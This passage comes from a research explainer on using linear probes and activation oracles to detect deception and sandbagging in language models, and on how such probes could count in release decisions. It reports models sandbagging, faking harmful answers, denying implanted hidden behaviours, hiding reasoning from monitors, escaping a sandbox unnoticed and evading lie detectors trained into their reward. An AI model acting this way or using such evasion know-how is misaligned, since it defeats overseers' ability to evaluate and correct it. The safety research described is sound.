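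Training on correct answers can also fail if the examples come from the wrong task. After training on one science question, Cedar gained 17 points on capture-the-flag and 41 on tic-tac-toe. But Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task, gained nothing on that kind from training on others. Soopal and colleagues found that the circumstances matter too. They trained a sandbagging model on 50 correct maths solutions without mentioning an audit. When the prompt did mention one, the model's accuracy fell from 4% to 1%, whereas successful training would have raised it.

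For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct example to train on, and outside testers often aren't allowed to train the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, could replace written examples, but a model might learn to do well only during training. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* describes a study in which this partly happened. Training on examples reduced the sandbagging, but reinforcement learning then brought some of it back, because the models had learned to answer correctly in training and keep underperforming in deployment. To prevent this, developers would have to make training and deployment look the same to the model, including the system configuration and prompt format.

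## What do probes add to reading a model's answers and reasoning?

A developer can have a strong language model read every answer and chain of thought, so a probe is worth running only if it adds something, such as catching lies that the reader misses or doing the same work with far less compute. In most tests so far, probes have roughly matched capable readers, though some results favor probes and others favor the readers. But answers and chains of thought are becoming less informative, which may strengthen the case for probes.

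A probe's low cost matters most after release, when a developer may have millions of conversations to check. Before release, a test with a few thousand answers is small enough for an expensive model to read in full, so a probe adds something only if it catches deception or sandbagging that the expensive model misses.

A probe can add to reading a model's answers and reasoning if it catches lies that the reader misses, which comparing the two detectors' accuracy doesn't show. Suppose a test contains 100 lies, and the reader and the probe each catch 80. If they miss the same 20, running both still catches only 80. If their misses are unrelated, running both catches about 96. Running both also combines their false alarms, so a fair comparison should tighten the thresholds until the pair flags no more honest answers than the reader alone.

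A more direct measure is the gain when a text monitor also receives white-box information, such as the probe's score for the answer it is reading. Using AUROC, the gain is

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}(\text{text and probe}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{text alone})$$

A gain near zero means the probe added little information beyond what the monitor could get from the text. The gain also depends on how much of the text the monitor receives. In FAR.AI's agent tests, for example, a probe could have added information just by detecting an instruction that the text monitors didn't receive. To find out what the activations themselves contribute, an evaluator should give the monitor all the text the model had.

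### Faked answers to harmful requests

Probes have clearly beaten some text readers on models that give fake harmful answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) studied models that respond to a harmful request with instructions that look real but don't work. For example, the open model QwQ-32B described how to make two chemicals that do not exist. Developers measure resistance to jailbreaks by counting harmful answers, so fake ones inflate the count.

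The team gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing, complying and faking. Some often chose to fake, while others, including GPT-5, almost never did. The team found no reliable way to predict which models would fake. Grok 3 was honest, but Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not, and a model's tendency to lie on the MASK benchmark was unrelated to its tendency to fake. When the team told models to fake, the more capable ones produced more convincing answers, which fooled all eight automated judges, including two that used GPT-5-mini.

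The probes followed Apollo's method and averaged their scores over the reasoning and the answer. On three models with 32 billion parameters, they flagged 99.6% to 100% of the faked answers, but only 0.5% to 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests. That comparison is weak by itself, because a probe could separate the two groups by topic.

A second test deals with this problem. The researchers told the models to sabotage their answers to maths problems rewritten as harmful requests. They kept only problems that a model could solve in a harmless version, so a wrong answer was probably deliberate. A right answer meant that the model had ignored the instruction. Since the instruction was the same in both cases and the subjects were similar, neither can explain why the probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

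Panfilov and colleagues also compared the probe with two language models that read both the reasoning and the answer. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of deliberate errors caught with the share of flags that are correct.

| Model tested | Probe | GPT-5 as monitor | GPT-4.1 nano as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 96.0 | 96.0 | 84.2 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 86.5 | 78.2 |
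| Qwen3-32B | 73.3 | 74.1 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 57.0 | 61.8 |
| Average of all eight models tested | 49.2 | 47.0 | 43.5 |

The probe and GPT-5 perform about equally well, given margins of error of around 12 points for Qwen3-32B and more for most of the smaller models. The probe's figures are also slightly inflated, because they come from whichever layer worked best.

The probe beat the judges that were given only the answer, but not a strong model that was also given the reasoning. The researchers think this monitor did well because the tested models often wrote down their intention to deceive. The probe and the monitors also flagged mostly the same answers as deceptive, so giving GPT-5 the probe's score would probably have improved its verdicts very little. The probe was less expensive to run, because it needs no second language model.

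There is good evidence that the probe detects something involved in the deception. Adding its direction to QwQ-32B's activations raised the share of deliberate errors to as much as 96%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 5%. The probe also worked on a version of QwQ-32B trained to give wrong answers without an instruction in the prompt.

However, the study reports that probes performed much worse on models whose chain of thought did not reflect what they were doing. An evaluator would most want a probe for these models, because a text monitor would struggle too. The averaging may partly explain the drop. If a model writes several hundred tokens about how to fake a recipe, the probe reads activations from all of them, and much of its score may come from a plan that anyone could read in the text. Boxo and colleagues saw a similar drop when sandbagging models never stated their intention.

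Even a probe that only matches a reasoning monitor could improve a jailbreak test. Suppose a judge counts 100 harmful answers, of which 60 are fakes. If a probe flagged all the fakes and 5% of the 40 real ones, removing the flagged answers would leave 38, close to the true count. But the 5% rate comes from ordinary requests, and the rate could be higher on harmful answers. If the probe flagged half of the real ones, the developer would count only 20 and underestimate the danger.

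### Adding white-box tools to an auditor

A monitor that only reads finished transcripts is a fairly weak baseline for judging a probe, because an auditor can also ask the model more questions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether white-box tools help an auditor that can already question the model. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. These behaviours included flattering the user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

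The agent always had ordinary chat access, and the researchers added one tool at a time. The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering (which adds a direction to the activations as the model writes), and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model seems about to produce. The study did not test a linear probe.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were all black-box:

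| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message instead of a reply | 53.2% |
| Completing a reply whose opening the auditor has written | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

These black-box tools put a model in unusual situations where it may reveal what it hides in normal conversation. They worked well only when a second model generated many varied inputs for them. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, they did no better than chat.

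The average effect of the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the models:

| How the model learned its behaviour | Lighter training to deny it | Stronger training to deny it |
|---|---|---|
| From documents describing the behaviour | +6.7 points | −3.5 points |
| From example conversations | Less than 1 point either way | −3.8 points |

Each group contains 14 models, so the overall average gain is about zero. The average is this low largely because honesty steering reduced the success rate by 13 points. The other four white-box tools must have raised it by about three points on average, a small gain that came mostly from the models that were easiest to audit.

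The runs show why useful information didn't always help the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent followed it with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. But on some models that were sceptical of AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, activation oracles raised them to 14, and two of the black-box tools reached 15.

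A linear probe might do better or worse than these tools because most of them suggest what a model might be hiding, while a deception probe scores a particular answer. The auditor must therefore think of the right question first. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis was easier for their agent than coming up with one, and a probe helps only with checking. A probe's false alarms could also distract an auditor, as the false admissions did. In AISI's auditing game, misleading probe scores made the human auditors more suspicious of Maple, which was benign.

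These test models may be easier to audit than real ones. The researchers implanted each behaviour with a small amount of narrow training, which tends to leave clear traces in the activations. That should favour white-box tools, so the tools' modest results are somewhat discouraging. But the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

### How long will text be enough?

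AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI has tracked monitorability in pre-release tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

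One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. These times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, but the increase suggests that a model could also plan a fairly complicated deception without writing about it.

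Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. The CoT-Control benchmark measures how often a model can follow an instruction about its own reasoning text, such as to avoid certain words. In March 2026, Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reported that 13 earlier models did this in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. On reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These tests measure whether a model can hide its reasoning when told to, and AISI has no figures on how often models do so in ordinary use. AISI also found that recent models struggle to leave something out consistently over tens of thousands of words.

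OpenAI describes the change in Astra as a decline in monitorability. When its researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. Some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning, only Astra's commands to its tools. OpenAI also reports that Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well behave better, but a model that is harder to monitor could also trigger fewer warnings for the same behaviour.

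A monitor that reads an agent's actions but not its reasoning can miss escapes from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the agent can reach. With such a monitor in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

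More text can make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of cases. The reasoning plausibly made the violations look justified, especially to a closely related model. Generally, though, *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better with the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer reasoning tends to make a model easier to monitor.

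A linear probe might help in such cases because it only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations. Writing a good excuse will change those activations, but the excuse can't persuade the probe as it might persuade a reader. A probe can also be applied when a model writes no reasoning, because the model still computes activations for every token of its answer or commands. However, probes have mostly succeeded on models that wrote their intentions down. FAR.AI's probes did well after the researchers removed the reasoning, but the model had already written it.

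Probes don't solve the problem of evaluation awareness either. If a model behaves honestly because it suspects a test, a deception probe has no lies to detect. In one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. An OpenAI study that Exame describes found such suspicions in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions it examined.

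None of AISI's published trend figures described here measures how well probes work. *Loss of Oversight*, a more general assessment by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from May 2026, used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might change. In a personal comment on that report, Taylor wrote that auditors can usually find a hidden goal that researchers built into a model, provided the model is aware of it, by using white-box techniques or by writing the start of the model's reply. Taylor also warned that today's conditions may be unusually easy. "Usually" seems optimistic given the results from AuditBench, where the average success rate ranged from 22% to 51% depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

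New kinds of model could make text even less useful. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns about designs in which models reason through repeated internal computation or agents exchange vectors instead of words. Activations might then be the main evidence of what a system is planning. A probe could still score them, but its training data would be harder to label, because researchers now rely heavily on readable reasoning to decide which answers are lies. OpenAI says it is investigating activation monitoring as one alternative to reading the chain of thought.

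### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations in words instead of giving a score. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues describe the method in *Activation Oracles*. The evaluator runs the suspect model on some text and saves its activation vectors at one or more tokens. The evaluator then writes the oracle a prompt containing a question, such as "Is this statement true?", and one placeholder for each saved vector. Early in the oracle's computation, a program adds the saved vectors to the oracle's activations at the placeholders.

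If $h$ is the oracle's activation vector at a placeholder and $v$ is the saved vector, the new vector is

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$ so that the oracle can handle vectors from different layers. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, a saved vector of $(0, 10)$ becomes $(0, 5)$, and adding this to $h$ gives $(3, 9)$. A saved vector of $(0, 1)$ gives the same result. The oracle therefore receives only the direction of a saved vector and not its length, whereas a linear probe would usually give these two vectors different scores.

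The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words that came before or after the saved activations. Training took 10 GPU hours for an oracle that reads Qwen3-8B and 90 for one that reads Llama-3.3-70B. The oracle can then read fine-tuned versions of its model without more training.

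In one test, models gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, where the models followed hidden instructions written in code, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of three tests with secrets.

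| | Linear probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A few hundred statements in Apollo's recipe | About a million examples |
| Cost of use | One weighted sum per token | Running a language model for every question |
| Questions it can answer | One, fixed in training | Any that the evaluator can put into words |
| Output | A score | Text |
| After further training of the model | Often needs new weights | Can work unchanged |
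| How to check it | Count its errors on labelled answers | Compare its answers with known facts and rule out guesses from the text |

Running a probe takes far less computation than running an oracle. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 activations per layer, a probe needs about 8,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an oracle of the same size as the model needs roughly 16 billion. That is manageable for a few thousand test answers, but using the oracle for live monitoring would take about as much computation as running another copy of the model.

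An oracle's flexibility is useful when the evaluator doesn't know what to look for. A deception probe can flag an answer about pathogens but can't identify what the model is hiding, while an oracle could suggest a possibility. But the oracle might also invent a convincing answer or merely paraphrase the text near the activations. For example, if an oracle reports that a trading bot is hiding a tip, it may only have recovered the words of the tip, which a text monitor could already read in the transcript.

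The secret-word test is a good check because the word appears nowhere in the text, but few questions about a real model have such a clear answer. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports some success on tasks similar to the oracle's training and little on tasks relevant to safety, and reports that it was very hard to judge how well the oracles worked. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes several improvements, including better training conversations, activations from several layers and tokens, and text the model wrote itself.

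An evaluator could make an oracle easier to check by asking it only yes-or-no questions and using the probability it gives to "yes" as a score. The evaluator could then measure the oracle's false-positive rate, as with a probe, and calculate how much the oracle adds to a text monitor. But this gives up much of the flexibility that justifies the extra resources an oracle needs. It may be better to use an oracle to suggest what a model is hiding, then test that suggestion with a probe and further questions to the model.

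## What would a probe have to show to count in a release decision?

A developer could treat a probe result as a reason to investigate a model before releasing it, or as evidence that the model is safe. Existing probes may be good enough to justify an investigation, but they are far from good enough to establish safety. Establishing safety would require knowing how many lies a probe misses in a model nobody understands yet.

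### Two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope and a strong hope for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one auditing tool among several, and it is useful if it helps catch bad behaviour that the other tools miss. Even a detector that responds to something that often accompanies lying, such as general misbehaviour, would help. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal.

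A red team and a blue team can test the weak hope, that a detector helps catch harmful models, without settling whether the models were lying. The red team builds models that do something harmful, and the blue team must show that it catches more of them with the detector than without it, at a tolerable rate of false alarms. To support the strong hope, that the detector identifies lies, the red team must also prove that each model believed the opposite of what it said. This is circular, because such a proof is itself a kind of lie detection.

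The ultimate aim is to prevent harm, and even a perfect lie detector would find nothing if a model had a bad goal but wasn't aware enough of it to report it. However, a model probably needs to be aware of its goal to pursue a sophisticated plan across many conversations without being caught. Evidence that it holds such a goal would also be more informative than a single dangerous action, which might be a mistake that is unlikely to recur.

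The weak hope covers many uses. In 2025, Cleo Nardo and two co-authors published a list of 18 applications of deception probes. Cooney and colleagues cite it for auditing, monitoring and investigating incidents. Smith and colleagues also cite it, and mention using detectors to reduce deception during training, for example by giving them to AI systems that debate each other. But using a probe to train a model may make that probe unreliable as a check before release.

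People at the leading developers disagree about how realistic the strong hope is. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other problems. He expects such scans to become a key part of testing and deploying the most capable models, and says Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, a personal essay written partly in response, argues that neither internal nor text-based methods are likely to become highly reliable against superintelligent systems. It still supports using internal methods as one part of a portfolio, because their errors may differ from those of the other parts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says interpretability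 is "very far from achieving the level of confidence required" to carry much weight in an argument that a model is safe.

### Where a probe would fit in a safety case

Such an argument is called a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Nuclear power and aviation use safety cases. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, so a gap in the evidence counts against release.

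A probe could help with two kinds of safety case. If the developer argues that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the evaluator has to rule out sandbagging. If the developer argues that a capable model would not use its abilities to do harm, the evaluator needs evidence about the model's goals. In both cases, the developer would be using a clean probe result to claim that sandbagging or harmful goals are absent.

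Even showing with 95% confidence that a model has no dangerous goal would be only part of the case for release. In an illustrative example, Buhl and colleagues set the limit for unacceptable risk at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The remaining 5% chance that the model has a dangerous goal is 500,000 times that limit, so the developer would need other safeguards that make a catastrophe extremely unlikely even if the model has the goal.

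### AISI's argument from claim to evidence

Cooney and colleagues sketch what it would take to show a less than 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal to copy itself out of its developer's control. Nobody can check that belief directly. If the model denies having the goal and the detector doesn't flag the denial, the 5% claim depends on how often the detector misses lies of this kind and on whether the tests that measured its miss rate resemble the real situation.

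| What the argument needs | Evidence so far | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A low upper limit on the miss rate | At 2% false positives, FAR.AI's axial probe missed a median of 60% of lies about hidden goals | Measurable, but much too high |
| Test cases in which the model believed the opposite of what it said | Reasoning that mentions the secret, and matching behaviour in new situations | Partly supported |
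| No special behaviour while researchers test the detector | No direct study | Unsupported |
| Test conditions at least as hard as real training | Models that nobody trained to evade the detector | Unsupported |

A low miss rate on a few test models would not be enough. If a detector catches every one of $n$ independent deceptive models, the evaluator can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below

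$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

AISI trained 13 model organisms. A detector that caught all 13 could still miss up to 21% of deceptive models. The real uncertainty is larger because the organisms are not independent. They have only seven hidden behaviours and two closely related base models among them, and testing thousands of transcripts from the same organisms would not solve this. The 21% figure also assumes that the organisms are a fair sample of the deceptive models a developer might produce, and nobody can show that they are.

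Cooney and colleagues list three sources of evidence for what a model believes in a test case. The first is behaviour, such as the model revealing the belief in another context. The second is the model's internals, although the methods for reading these are unreliable. The third is how the model got the belief, since it has probably accepted a plausible fact in its prompt and probably remembers widely known facts from training. They advise against using models that underperform unless they see a password, because these may only be following a reflex. They also warn that a check can change the belief it is meant to reveal. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" is probably harmless, but supplying part of the answer may not be.

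The requirement of no special behaviour means that a model must not act differently when it recognises that a detector is being tested. Otherwise it could tell easily detectable lies during the test and save subtler ones for later, which would make the detector look better than it is. Cooney and colleagues think this problem may be easier to address than other forms of sandbagging, because researchers can measure how well a model evades a detector, so a red team could train its models to evade as well as they can. It is unclear whether this training would work, or whether it would make the models' beliefs harder to verify.

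Red teams have far less computing power and data than a frontier developer, so they can't easily match test conditions to real training. If training at full scale produces lies that are harder to detect, a detector's results on small test models will be too optimistic. A red team might compensate by training directly against the detector and trying a wider range of models, but nobody knows by how much. Cooney and colleagues don't expect anyone can make the whole argument with high confidence today, and they are unsure whether anyone ever will.

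### Why a flag is worth more than a clean result

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a particular hidden goal and would lie about it. The evaluator asks about the goal, and the model denies having it. Assume the probe performs as FAR.AI's axial probe did at the median, catching 40% of lies and flagging 2% of honest denials. If the probe flags the denial, the probability that the model has the goal rises from 20% to 83%. If the probe doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to 13%.

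In general, if $\pi$ is the starting probability, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the probability that the model has the goal after a clean result is

$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

The table shows the miss rate that a check with a 2% false-positive rate would need to bring this down to 5%. The last column gives the number of independent deceptive models the check would have to catch, without missing any, to establish a miss rate that low with 95% confidence.

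| Starting probability | Highest tolerable miss rate | Test models needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 5 |
| 20% | 21% | 13 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 57 |
| 80% | 1.3% | 231 |

A clean probe result gives the most assurance when the evaluator already had little reason to suspect the model of deception or sandbagging. Estimating how likely either is before running the probe takes judgment, and a developer in a hurry to release the model has a motive to choose a low estimate.

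Asking the same question a hundred times can make up for a high miss rate if the probe misses lies at random, but it may not if the misses share a cause. FAR.AI's model with a goal for enterprise customers seemed not to believe it had the goal when it spoke to free users, so an evaluator would have learned no more from a hundred unflagged denials on the free tier than from one.

A flag remains useful even if the error rates are wrong. If the probe really flags 10% of honest denials instead of 2%, a flag raises the probability from 20% to 50%, which still justifies an investigation, and the investigation can correct the probe's mistake. A mistaken clean result is more dangerous because it gives people a reason to stop looking. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that in ordinary tests, a model that hides a property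 throughout an evaluation leaves the same record as a model that never had it. The paper treats probes as part of the remedy, but a probe with an unknown miss rate has much the same weakness.

### How a release rule might read

In AISI's auditing game, the probes pointed to one of the two sandbagging models, but the blue team didn't know how much weight to give that result. A rule written before the test would have settled the question. No standard rule exists, so here is an invented example for the test with 200 pathogen questions.

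| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Calibration data | The release candidate's answers to 3,000 harmless biology questions, together with honest confessions and fiction, all chosen before the test |
| Threshold | The score that 2% of answers exceed in whichever of these groups scores highest |
| Trigger | Ten or more flags among the 200 pathogen answers |
| Investigation | Reviewers from outside the development team read the flagged answers, question the model further, and retest a copy after training it on a correct answer |
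| Decision | The board decides whether to release the model and gives its reasons in writing |

If the false-positive rate on the pathogen questions is also 2%, and errors are independent, an honest model will get about four flags and has less than a 1% chance of getting ten. If the rate is 5%, an honest model will trigger an investigation slightly more than half the time. These unnecessary investigations would only be a nuisance, but a rule that automatically blocked release at ten flags would be indefensible.

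The rule would catch large-scale sandbagging more reliably than small-scale sandbagging. Suppose the probe catches 40% of deliberately wrong answers and flags 1% of honest ones. If all 142 wrong answers were deliberate, it would flag about 57 of them. If only 20 were deliberate, the model would reach ten flags about half the time. And if the probe doesn't respond to this kind of sandbagging, as with one of the models in the auditing game, the model will pass. The board should therefore not treat fewer than ten flags as evidence for release, and would have to justify the release on other evidence.

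The rule should also specify the probe's training data, because a probe trained on data that doesn't match the task can be useless. In FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a probe trained on data from the task caught 90% of lies in Qwen models while flagging 1.9% of honest responses. Probes trained on other data flagged between 43% and 67% of honest responses at the same detection rate.

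Seth and Sankarapu propose a more formal procedure for an outside verifier. An independent body sets minimum standards before the test, including an AUROC of at least 0.95 for the probe. The developer and the verifier may agree on stricter ones. The verifier then tries to reproduce the developer's results within a fixed computing budget and publishes the outcome, whatever it is. The probe is one of three kinds of evidence. The developer must also show which components of the model cause the behaviour, and that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training.

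Fixing the standards in advance and publishing failures are good ideas, but an AUROC of 0.95 is a poor minimum. Seth and Sankarapu took it from the range that Apollo reported, which was measured on prompted lies, and a minimum AUROC does not limit false alarms. The procedure also covers only claims that a verifier can test on new examples, for instance that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would not show that a model has no hidden goals.

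Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator decides whether to release the model. This separates the people who want to launch the model from those who judge the evidence, but a board may not understand what a probe result means. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the safety argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and that they record what they don't understand. For example, a board member could be asked to predict how the number of flags would change if the probe's threshold were set using everyday chat. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind for a fictional robotics company but haven't yet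 tried them on anyone.

### When the developer trains on the probe

A probe is an independent check only if the model's training has not selected for passing it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (FAR.AI, 2025) tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. Simulated reviewers preferred lies they didn't notice and disliked lies that the detector flagged. When the detector caught more than 80% of lies, the trained models lied in less than 25% of their responses. With weaker detectors, some models lied in more than 85%. Models that still lied were almost never caught at the detector sensitivity used in training.

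An honest model and an evasive one both produce few flags, so the developer could not tell them apart by running the same probe again before release and would need another method.

FAR.AI's later study found that larger models were easier to keep honest. With a detector that caught 99% of lies in the training data, the share of responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Even 14% is a problem if the detector is to be used as a check. If it had still missed only 1% of lies, undetected lies could have made up at most 1% of responses, so its miss rate on the trained 405-billion-parameter model must have been at least 14%. A miss rate measured before training therefore can't be assumed to hold for the trained model, though some of the increase may have come from the change from prewritten text to the model's own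 responses.

A developer can also weaken the check by retraining and retesting a model until it passes, even without using the probe's scores in training. Suppose the check catches 95% of deceptive models. If each retrained version is still deceptive and has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten versions passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. A release rule should therefore require developers to report every version they tested, including those that failed.

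Keeping a second probe out of training would help, but only to the extent that it differs from the first. Suppose that both probes have weights of length 1, and that training shifts the activations on lies by a distance $c$ against the first probe's weights $w_1$. The second probe's score then changes by

$$w_2 \cdot (-c\,w_1) = -c\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sets of weights. If the cosine is 0.5, the second probe loses half as much as the first. Two probes trained on the same statements may be so similar that the second offers little protection.

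Developers can also damage a check by accident. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes at least two incidents in which Anthropic unintentionally trained models against their chains of thought. The incidents affected Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic didn't know how much the training had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. These incidents involved text rather than probes, but they show why an evaluator needs to see a model's training history and can't rely on the developer's intentions alone.

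### What outside evaluators would need

An outside tester who can only exchange messages with a model can't run a probe on it. Seth and Sankarapu report that the access developers voluntarily give outside testers yields overwhelmingly behavioural evidence. To run a deception probe, the tester would need the activations of the exact version the developer plans to release, on text the tester chooses, including follow-up questions. The tester would also need to train a new probe for that version and compare the version with others that had similar but harmless training, since some probes detect fine-tuning instead of sandbagging.

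A tester could check a probe without the model's weights if the developer sent the model's activations. For 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each, recording six layers with 4,096 activations per token produces about 12 billion numbers, or roughly 25 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A developer could easily send that, but the tester would have to trust that the activations came from the right model and that nobody had altered them.

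Seth and Sankarapu would solve this by running the test inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps the weights secret and proves which program it ran. They consider this feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but think it would take too much extra computation to be practical for models with more than about 405 billion. For now, outside evaluators of the largest models would therefore have to work on the developer's own machines or trust the activations that the developer sends.

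## Have developers used probes in release decisions?

No developer appears to have said publicly that it released, delayed or changed a model because of a deception probe. Anthropic has come closest. It has examined models' activations before release since at least Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, and has published some of the results. However, it has mostly used methods other than linear probes, and it gives other reasons for its release decisions. Linear probes are used in commercial products, but to detect users seeking help with weapons or hacking rather than models that lie.

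A method can play a part in a release without deciding it, so it helps to separate four levels of use.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | Researchers test the method with no release at stake | Apollo's probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |
| Run before release | The developer applies the method to a model it is about to release | Natural language autoencoders on Claude Opus 4.6 |
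| Reported | The developer publishes the result in the model's system card | Steering on Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Decisive | The developer gives the result as a reason to release, delay or change the model | No public case for a deception probe |

A developer can run a test without reporting it at the time, so the lack of public reports doesn't prove that no developer has run a deception probe. In February 2026, the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 listed three interpretability methods: activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features. In May, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) described a fourth method that Anthropic had used in its audit of that model. The conclusion that developers haven't used probes in release decisions is best supported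 for Anthropic, less well supported for OpenAI, and little more than a presumption for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### How Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied mainly on text to look for sandbagging by Opus 4.6. It randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its tests of dangerous capabilities and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade each one for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, or any sign that the model had considered either. A researcher then reviewed the grader's responses for every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging.

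Anthropic also compared versions of the model saved at different points in training. If a model learns to sandbag partway through, it should get worse at tasks it could do before. The team flagged any task on which an earlier version's 30th-percentile result beat a later version's 70th-percentile result, and found eight among about 200. Anthropic could explain six of them, for example by later versions refusing more often. The other two concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After a brief investigation, the team attributed those drops to harmless variation but did not fully understand them.

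A sandbagging probe run on those two tasks could give a false alarm, because it would compare two stages of training, and Soopal and colleagues found that probes can mistake a difference in training for sandbagging. Comparing versions, meanwhile, can't detect a model that held back from the start. Anthropic concedes that subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected if the model never wrote about it.

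Opus 4.6 was also less likely than Opus 4.5 to reveal its plans in its reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, where the prompt tells an agent to carry out a harmful side task in secret, Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning in 26% of runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in 74%.

Anthropic's main white-box check was steering. The researchers recorded the model's activations under two prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary conversation, and subtracted one set from the other:

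$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{conversation}}$$

While the model worked through an evaluation, they subtracted a small multiple of this vector from its activations $h$ at every layer:

$$h' = h - 0.1\,k\,v$$

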